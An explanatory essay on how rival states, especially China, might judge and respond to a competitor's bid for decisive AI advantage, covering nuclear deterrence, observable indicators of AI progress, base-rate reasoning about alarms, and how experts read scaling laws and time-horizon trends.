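# How rival states perceive and respond to a competitor's pursuit of decisive AI advantage

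## What is a decisive AI advantage, and what must a rival believe before it reacts?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for a state to get its way against all rivals and to keep doing so. *2025 letter* (Dan Wang, 2025), an annual essay on China and technology, traces the phrase to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* applied it to a technology sufficient for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines such an advantage as the ability to prevail "across all levers of power" and to hold that position indefinitely, which requires much more than military superiority.

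Some strategists think that the state with the most capable AI could gain such an advantage, and this idea has affected policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how it spread through American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, along with the beliefs that very capable AI was imminent and would arrive suddenly. Washington then tried to slow China by restricting its supply of advanced chips. The United States is currently the leading state, meaning it is ahead in AI and is pursuing, or seems to others to be pursuing, a decisive advantage. China is the main rival, meaning the state that must decide how to respond.

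All this depends on a forecast about AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence would be far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it may be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

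People who expect either of these soon usually point to scaling trends, the regular gains in AI performance as computing power, data and algorithms improve. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, estimates that developers trained today's largest models with more than ten billion times the computing used for the largest models of 2010, and performance rose steadily along the way. In autumn 2024 developers found that models also do much better on hard problems when they spend more computing on reasoning before they answer. Since then the best models have gained 14 points a year on a capability index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way.

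Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, could make progress much faster, because each better system would speed up the research behind the next. A very fast form of this is called an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably already visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI developers. Faster research matters for the balance of power because it fits more progress into a given lead. If research ran ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would amount to almost six years of progress at the ordinary pace.

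### How a lead in AI could become dominance

A superintelligent system might break into a rival's military command networks and cripple them. It might design weapons the rival cannot counter, or run influence operations that sway another country's politics. Or the advantage might compound, because better AI speeds up research, which brings faster growth, cheaper arms and still better AI. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier rate, and the United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, whose value as a deterrent depends on being hard to find. The winner could also act to make its position permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", in which the first state with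 superintelligence uses threats or war to stop every other AI programme.

Nuclear weapons stand in the way of most of this. A state that can still destroy an attacker's cities after absorbing the worst attack possible has a secure second strike, and it is very hard to push such a state around on matters it considers vital. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the problem with 80,000 Hours, a podcast, in March 2026. They see three ways to take a second strike away:

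- find and destroy the whole arsenal at once, in what strategists call a splendid first strike;
- disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate;
- build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survives.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most concrete case that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, by changing the relative costs of attack and defence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to outspend the attacker ten to one. But aerospace is mostly white-collar work (design, testing, compliance), so Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, perhaps more for some items. If an interceptor cost $100,000, it would be a tenth of the price of the missile. The leading state could then afford radar satellites that spot the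 wakes of submarines, underwater drones that follow them and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Its rival, still paying the old prices, would spend more on each new silo than the leading state spent on defeating it.

### The case against a decisive advantage

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that advanced AI would make a disarming strike work. He begins his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) by objecting that if we may credit AI with any ability that physics allows, there is nothing left to discuss. He asks instead what a very capable AI would still struggle to do. A disarming strike has to succeed against every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden cache at nearly the same time. That takes thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse, so even a brilliant planner could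 not reliably estimate the chance of success.

The rival would also take countermeasures, many of them cheap. It can build decoys, move launchers at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add netting over roads to the list, and note that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine would be enough to ruin the attacker's plan. None of these measures requires AGI. North Korea shows how much protection even a modest arsenal can provide. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic weight and still cannot make it give up anything it cares about.

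Pimpale's cost argument addresses some of this. It works well against silos and extra missiles, which are expensive, but rather badly against netting, decoys and smuggling. It also requires the leading state to keep its cost advantage for the years it would take to fill an orbit with satellites, while a rival could see the buildup and would have strong reason to respond.

Slow deployment is a further obstacle. Turning an idea into a working weapon takes factories, training and thousands of small decisions, and Fearon expects a lag almost always. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast with a wired jaw. But the rival's bureaucracy may be slow too. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI turns into military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts, and if the state adapts too slowly,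 a window of vulnerability opens. Something like this happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the Soviet navy was slow to make its submarines quieter and the Americans became good at tracking them, though never good enough for a disarming strike. A new window might be hard to notice. Rivals can see satellites and sensors, but they would see little sign of better analysis of data that the United States already collects.

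Wang doubts that an American lead in AI would last long enough to be decisive, unless it were decisive immediately. China is behind "but not by years", and its companies would probably build a superintelligence soon after an American one appeared, much as the Soviet Union followed the United States in building the bomb. Sam Roggeveen takes up this point in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, noting that having the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War but much less clearly in the Cold War. Theft could shorten the lead further. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that developers cannot currently keep a determined state from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and that a capable thief could use them to catch up.

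A lasting advantage over a well-prepared nuclear power looks unlikely while the lead is a matter of months and the rival keeps adapting. An intelligence explosion is the key exception because it could change both conditions, and nobody knows enough to rule one out.

### Four beliefs

A rival government does not have to settle this dispute correctly before it acts. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, so that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike were a fantasy. To justify a drastic response, a government would have to believe four things:

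1. Such an advantage is possible.
2. The leading state is on course for it.
3. The leading state would use it against us.
4. We can still do something about it.

Patell and Guest observe that adversaries of the United States may well be unsure whether a decisive AI advantage is possible, whether America is on course for it and whether America would use it to threaten their survival. They may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case they could wait it out. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did and did not attack it, which gives some reason to doubt that America would use an AI advantage that way. Pimpale thinks that a rival could successfully sabotage the leading state's AI programme only early on, before the most capable systems exist.

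Because the beliefs form a chain, doubt about one weakens the whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials think each belief is 80 percent likely to be true, given the ones before it. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. If their scientists persuade them that American progress is about to stall, they might cut the second figure to 20 percent. The total then drops to about 10 percent, although nobody has changed their mind about American intentions or about what superintelligence could do. A plan to sabotage data centres at some risk of war may find support at 41 percent, but would be much harder to justify at 10 percent. Cheaper measures, such as spending more on their own AI or on better-hidden missiles, can be worth the money even if the danger is remote. Some leaders may still be frightened enough at 10 percent to go further, because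 the survival of the state is at stake.

### The security dilemma

Even a leading state with no wish to dominate anyone can set off this chain, because steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. The United States, for example, left the treaty that limited missile defences and built more of them. Fearon notes that Russian worry about this seems to have contributed to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield can stop. Both sides could call their actions defensive, but neither ended up safer. AI makes the problem worse because the same model can be used in a hospital or for military targeting, and no one can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles. Each side may then try to protect its deterrent with more launchers, more decoys and looser control over who may fire, and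 Winter-Levy warns that such moves increase distrust and the risk of accidents. Reassurance is also difficult because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future power, which is known as the commitment problem.

### Where the United States and China stand in late 2026

American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in late November that the gap stood at six to seven months and might grow to nine. On the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 47. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that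 the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months if Chinese developers could not learn from American work as it appears. Chinese developers also work with only about a sixteenth as much computing power as the American total, by the estimate in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

On other measures, the two countries look almost level. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) relayed a figure from Stanford University's AI Index that put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in spring. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent in October and called it the lowest on record. These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because a percentage gap depends heavily on the scale. Seven months of progress is about eight points on Epoch's index, or some 5 percent of the 152 points that OpenAI's GPT-5.2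 scored in December 2025, while 47 is 28 percent below 65. The gap also depends on who released a model last. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* noted that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September. An official in either capital can therefore find a respectable figure to support the belief that China has nearly caught up, or that it has not.

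Private firms build most of these models, but people abroad often see the firms as arms of the state. When DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent, beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest quote. They have some reason to see American firms this way, since the Pentagon has made awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI. Americans also link Chinese AI work to the state. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes of "CCP-associated projects" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party) in a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Readers in Beijing may therefore mistake a San Francisco executive's promise of superintelligence to investors for American policy.

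## What can a rival see of a competitor's AI progress?

A rival that fears a decisive AI advantage first has to work out whether the leading state is on course for one. Anyone can test a released model, buy a satellite photograph of a data centre or read a company's accounts, but these are only a rough guide to capability. A few companies hold most of the evidence that would settle the question.

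### Released models and published research

Released models are the best public evidence, because testing them measures capability directly. Repeating the tests on each new model also shows how fast the leading state is moving. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for instance, uses public test scores to show that progress sped up in 2024. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. On this measure, called the time horizon, progress sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

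Tests by outsiders can still underestimate a model's abilities. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving as they use more computing power on a task, even well beyond the most they used on any one task in training. A ministry that tests such a model with modest computing power will underestimate it.

Papers and patents are a poorer guide to progress. China leads the world in AI publications and holds about 74 percent of granted AI patents, according to figures collected in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), but its best models still trail American ones. A paper matters if it contains a method that works, which may become clear only when someone builds a model with it.

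### Data centres, power and chips

Large data centres are hard to hide, and outsiders can estimate their capacity in some detail. In November 2026 Epoch AI studied a campus that Huawei is building at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the researchers measured and counted the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and from that inferred an electrical capacity of 286 megawatts. The capacities of the site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts) gave two rough checks on this figure. The researchers then used Huawei's chip sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation, to estimate that the buildings held about 113,000 Ascend chips. Together these match about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the usual yardstick. Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of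 the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China looks closer to the United States when the two are compared by electricity supply rather than by computing power. It has about 24 gigawatts of data centres in operation, 43 percent of the American total of 56, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). But it has only about a sixteenth of the American computing power for training, partly because Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing as Chinese ones with the same power. Qian thinks Americans often overrate China in this way, by treating resources as capabilities.

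Chip purchases should be a closer guide, but nobody outside has a reliable count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented capacity, and estimated the total at the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s. A second analyst at ChinaTalk started from the work that Chinese chatbots, surveillance systems and other services do, and got 2.8 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second estimate assumes that a fifth of China's chips are running at any moment. The plausible range is 10 to 30 percent, which would give a total of 5.6 million at the low end and 1.9 million at the high end.

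The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the total at 4.6 million chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Chinese companies use about a million of these through foreign cloud services, so photographs of China would not show them. A raw count can also mislead by including chips of very different kinds. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China makes 60 percent of the world's mainstream chips, but ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that this probably includes the chips in washing machines.

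Even when outsiders cannot tell how many AI chips China has, they can be fairly confident of an upper limit on how many it will have. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

### What computing power leaves out

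All these methods measure computing power, but capability also depends on algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that some models trained below that level advanced the frontier.

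Public estimates had typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed estimates of this kind, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with computing power equal to about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he halved the figure in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He also pointed out that the word "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

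This changes how the Horinger estimate looks. Seven percent of Colossus 2 sounds harmless. But an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that, so 81,000 of them would do

81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

and would reach 10²⁶ in about 36 days. Huawei's site could in principle do the training run for a frontier model in five weeks, if its owner had Anthropic's algorithms and data and could keep that many Ascend chips working together. Those are large conditions, and a satellite cannot check them.

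Computing power still matters. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems. The size of a country's data centres therefore remains a decent guide to how much AI research it can do, though a worse guide to who has the best model.

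Even measurements published by the companies themselves can mislead a rival. In November OpenAI published its pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins (lower is better), and Anthropic followed with its own. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, lists a loss of 0.876 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 0.902 for its o3. A rival with only these numbers would have picked GPT-4.5 as the better model, but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's in-house capability index, with 149 to GPT-4.5's 137.

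### Money, staff and silence

Spending gives rivals early warning because data centres take time to build, usually 18 to 24 months in America and 12 to 18 in Inner Mongolia. Estimating capability from the amounts spent is much harder. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts $102 billion, a ratio of 7.5 to one. For private AI investment in 2025 the ratio was 23 to one, though Chinese state funds complicate the comparison. A rival could not infer from either ratio that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones.

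A laboratory that recruits chip designers, or whose best-known researchers all drop out of public view, may be starting something new. But staff numbers are a weaker sign of progress once AI does much of the work. Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the true figure could be far lower. Even a much smaller gain would let a laboratory speed up without hiring anyone.

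A sudden stop in publication can reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals, suspected a secret bomb project, and wrote to Stalin. The inference works only where people normally publish. AI laboratories usually keep the computing behind their models secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* notes. A rival would therefore struggle to tell whether a laboratory's silence was hiding a threatening project or was ordinary commercial secrecy.

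### Inside the laboratory

A rival that tests released models learns where the leading state was some months ago. Kaplan's charts include three Claude models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. 机器之心 reports that they scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on its index. Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 179.4. Anthropic therefore had a better model in September than the one it released in November, and by November it had an unreleased model that scored almost seven points higher than the released one. Its best released models had gained 9.5 points since June, and at that rate seven points is three or four months of progress.

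The delay also varies. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Outsiders learned of the model through a leak, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #162*.

METR has had the closest outside look at AI development before release. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's private data and interviewing its staff. According to the Indian Express, it found that the company's models have been improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this and attributed most of it to help from AI, so a rival that tracked progress by counting chips would have had no reason to notice the change.

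Testing the public models also would not have settled whether the pace of progress had changed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz observes that someone with only those models' scores could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, an interpretation that the internal models rule out.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version of the same report called a speedup of two times or more plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated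 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Full recursive self-improvement would be even harder to see, because it is software running on chips the company already owns. The chips use about the same power whether they serve customers or run experiments. The company would not need to buy equipment, hire anyone or publish anything. It might have to divert computing power from customers, who would notice slower service or higher prices, but an ordinary chip shortage has the same effects. The first clear sign could be a far better model, which the company might not release. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, urges AI companies to publish the measurements of algorithmic progress that outsiders would need to judge whether such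 an explosion is coming.

A slowdown is just as hard to check. Anthropic says it delayed its next big training run from November to January, but, as Tech Trenches complains, nobody outside the company can verify either date.

### Leaks and espionage

Only spying could reveal a competitor's internal models. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), thinks this spying is easier for China than for the United States. American laboratories have lax security, while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic counterintelligence. Chinese firms partly offset this American disadvantage by increasingly publishing their models' weights, which anyone can examine.

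Intelligence services can still miss a great deal. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggests that American intelligence had given them little warning. DeepSeek had spent much less than American companies did on comparable models, which it attributed partly to better algorithms. Leaked material also needs checking. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* compares the technical claims in a leaked DeepSeek transcript with supply-chain data and engineering estimates to find out which are credible. A government that fears sabotage also has good reason to plant false information that makes its programme look less advanced.

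### Can states watch each other well enough?

These gaps matter most to anyone who wants states to keep each other in check. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each power deters the others from a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Arnold objects that this requires each side to know when such a bid is under way, and gives four reasons why it might not:

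- Chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, since a new algorithm or architecture can matter as much.
- A breakthrough may come faster than an intelligence service can detect it and a government can respond.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, share the work, so there is too much to watch.
- Spying raises tension by itself, and the access that lets a state monitor a rival's model also lets it steal the model.

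Arnold worries about errors in both directions. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence, and order an attack. Or it might fail to notice a new model architecture until it is too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They accept that it could push states into early or mistaken escalation, but argue that their proposed data centre inspections and methods for verifying where chips are would make this less likely. They also cite projections in which fully automated AI research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave a rival plenty of time to act.

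Their first point is a fair defence of MAIM, but it leaves the rival as badly informed as before. Inspections would help a good deal if states agreed to them, but none has yet. The point about timing is weaker, because months of warning are useful only to a rival that knows when the process began. Progress at Anthropic sped up in about October 2025, but independent researchers, whom the company had invited in, did not confirm this until November 2026.

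### How often would an alarm be real?

Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the leading state is making a decisive bid. It has an indicator, perhaps a burst of data-centre construction, that fires in 80 percent of cases where a bid is real and in 10 percent of cases where it isn't. These numbers are invented, but they describe a better indicator than most of those above. In a thousand such situations, the results would be:

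| | Indicator fires | Indicator stays quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive bid | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No decisive bid | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The indicator fires 135 times and is right 40 times, so the chance that an alarm is real is 40 / 135, or about 30 percent. An official who remembers only that the indicator catches 80 percent of real bids could easily take an alarm as near proof. A government that attacked because of an alarm would be wrong about seven times in ten. False alarms outnumber correct ones because decisive bids are rare. A small error rate across the 950 cases with no bid produces 95 alarms, more than the 40 that come from catching most of the 50 real bids.

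A second indicator helps if it is independent of the first. When two equally good indicators both appear, the chance of a real bid rises to about 77 percent. But many public signals are not independent. A company that builds a large data centre also buys chips, uses more power and spends more money, so four signals may reflect one construction project. That project may exist only to serve more customers.

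The government could instead wait for stronger evidence. Suppose it used a stricter test that raised an alarm for 40 percent of real bids and in 2 percent of other cases. About half the alarms would be correct, but the test would miss 30 of the 50 bids instead of 10.

Missed bids are the bigger worry where progress comes from algorithms. When the original indicator does not fire, the estimated chance of a decisive bid falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent. But a laboratory that speeds up its progress using chips it already has may build nothing unusual. If the indicator fired for only 20 percent of such bids, and still fired in 10 percent of cases with no bid, its failure to fire would lower the estimate only to about 4.5 percent, and the government would learn almost nothing.

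## How might a rival's scientists and engineers read the scaling trends?

Few ministers can interpret a chart of training results, so even a government with good figures on its competitor depends on its scientists and engineers to explain them. Two experts can accept the same figures and still give opposite advice.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to the computing power, data or size used in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted the best-known early examples, mostly at OpenAI. (Three of the team, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei, are now among Anthropic's leaders.) They trained language models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. A token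 is a word or part of a word, and the error measures how badly a model predicts the next one. When the team chose the best model size for each budget, the error followed a simple rule:

error ∝ C^(−b)

Here C is the computing power that goes into training and b is a constant, which came out at about 0.05. The rule held while C grew a hundred-million-fold. Each tenfold increase multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so it cuts the error by about 11 percent. Starting from an error of 3.00, a number chosen for illustration, the rule gives:

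| Computing power | Error | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.26 |

One expert sees diminishing returns here, because each row uses ten times as much computing power as the last and improves the model by less. Halving the error would take about a million (2^20) times the computing power. Another expert sees dependable progress, because each tenfold increase has cut the error by the same fraction, and a laboratory can forecast the result before it spends the money.

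Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about how much an 11 percent cut in error improves a model's abilities, which the formula does not predict. A slightly lower error could mean better punctuation or a new ability to follow a long argument. Developers can also improve a model in ways this number doesn't measure, which is why o3 could outscore GPT-4.5 despite having a higher pretraining loss.

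The exponent is also open to dispute. Nobody could predict every next word in a text, so some error will always remain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore adds a constant floor to the formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the floor can easily make the exponent look less than half its real size. Suppose that 1.70 of the 3.00 in the table is floor. The first tenfold increase then cuts the removable error from 1.30 to 0.97, a drop of 25 percent instead of 11. An optimist could point to this faster improvement, while a pessimist could reply that the total error can never fall below the floor. Both could also cite Kaplan and colleagues, who saw no flattening at the top of their range but wrote that it must come eventually.

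*On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports similarly clean curves for models that learn to predict random walks (sequences of chance steps around a network), where there is nothing to understand. A rival's engineers could conclude that a smooth curve is not evidence of growing intelligence, or that so general a pattern is unlikely to stop just because models get bigger. Either way, they can't be sure what the next tenfold increase in scale will bring, because slopes differ from one setting to another.

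Diminishing returns would favour the state that is behind. If China and the United States each put the same share of their computing power into one model, with equally good algorithms, China's sixteenfold disadvantage would leave its model with only about 15 percent more error by the 2020 formula (16^0.05 ≈ 1.15). An adviser who takes this view would tell the government to spend on cheaper methods and on putting existing AI to use, rather than on matching American data centres. Sabotage would make little sense against a competitor whose extra spending brings smaller and smaller gains.

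An adviser who expects dependable progress would want chips, memory and power stations ordered at once, because they take years to arrive. The adviser might also want better protection for the nuclear deterrent, and talks with Washington while the gap is still only months.

### The length of task that AI can finish

Time horizons give engineers something closer to a measure of useful work. The latest come from METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On their tasks, which are mostly software, the best public models now have a horizon of up to 27 hours, and it is doubling about every 3.6 months. After t months it will be 27 × 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time, so a small disagreement about d soon becomes a large disagreement about AI:

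| Doubling time | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 27 hours | about 270 hours | about 2,700 hours |
| 7 months | 27 hours | about 90 hours | about 290 hours |

An adviser who expects a horizon of 90 hours, a little over two working weeks, could reasonably suggest looking again in a year, since people would still have to divide any big project into pieces and judge the results. At 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, one assignment could be a whole research project. An adviser who expects that would want decisions now, because a ministry that took a year to decide would face AI with ten times the horizon by then.

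The slower rate is plausible. METR's revised estimates from January 2026 put the doubling time at 196 days (about six and a half months) over the whole series but 131 days for models since 2023. An engineer who distrusts recent surges will fit the whole series, while one who thinks the trend has changed will fit only the models since 2023.

The horizon estimates are uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for a single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, examines the human completion times behind the estimates, which METR treats as exact even for tasks that few people or nobody finished. A systematic error in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the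 analysis. A rival should therefore worry less about the starting point than about the rate. If today's true horizon were 27 / 2.3, or about 12 hours, it would reach the forecast 270 hours only about four months late at the faster rate. The rate itself could still be off if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

A more serious objection is that test tasks are tidier than real ones. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the tests with data that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their own companies. He estimates the length of task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50 percent. He gets around nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for vague instructions and broken tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from the tests gives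 a figure 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would only delay the forecasts by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the faster rate. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would be a much bigger problem for the forecasts.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report on its own staff's use of AI, supports Naam on how long a task agents can complete, but less clearly on how fast that length is growing. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so the task length at which they succeed half the time is perhaps a tenth of METR's 27 hours. They also completed 35 percent of tasks that take four to eight hours, whereas in March they had completed only 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks. At success rates in this range, the horizon therefore more than doubled in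 seven months, even if Naam is right that it grew much more slowly at 80 percent.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to choices such as which line of research to pursue. For a rival, the most important technical question is probably how far the gains in checkable work carry over to judgement, and engineers can still disagree about the answer.

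### Chinese critics of large language models

At the start of 2025, many senior Chinese scientists were sceptical that large language models would lead to general AI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a January study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected their public statements and looked for the same doubts in their research. The team reviewed 63 relevant papers published since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that mentioned both general AI and large language models. It picked out 24 as examples of work on problems that keep language models from becoming general.

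The study shows that influential people held these doubts, but it can't show how common the doubts were. The team searched for work on shortcomings, so 24 out of 63 isn't a representative share. Several of the 24 papers also try to improve language models, such as one on more efficient ways to adapt a large model to new tasks, and a scientist can do that work without believing that language models are a dead end.

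Zhu Songchun, the bluntest critic, founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence on the premise that language models trained on big data cannot reach human-level thought. He compared building larger ones to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wanted to copy the structure of the brain. Two others accepted the scaling trends but thought scaling was not enough. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who founded the AI company Zhipu, said the scaling law "still has a long way to go", but he also wanted AI that acts in the world and learns from it. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also expected scaling to continue and wanted models to take in several senses in real time. A minister told only that all four "doubted language models" would not learn that two of them expected scaling to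 continue.

Some of their claims have fared badly since, and others are still open:

| Claim about language models | Who made it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They lack mathematical or logical reasoning | Zhu; Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University | Overtaken: Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis |
| More parameters alone will not produce general AI | Zhu; Li Wu of Beijing Normal University | Untested in this form, because developers also added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning |
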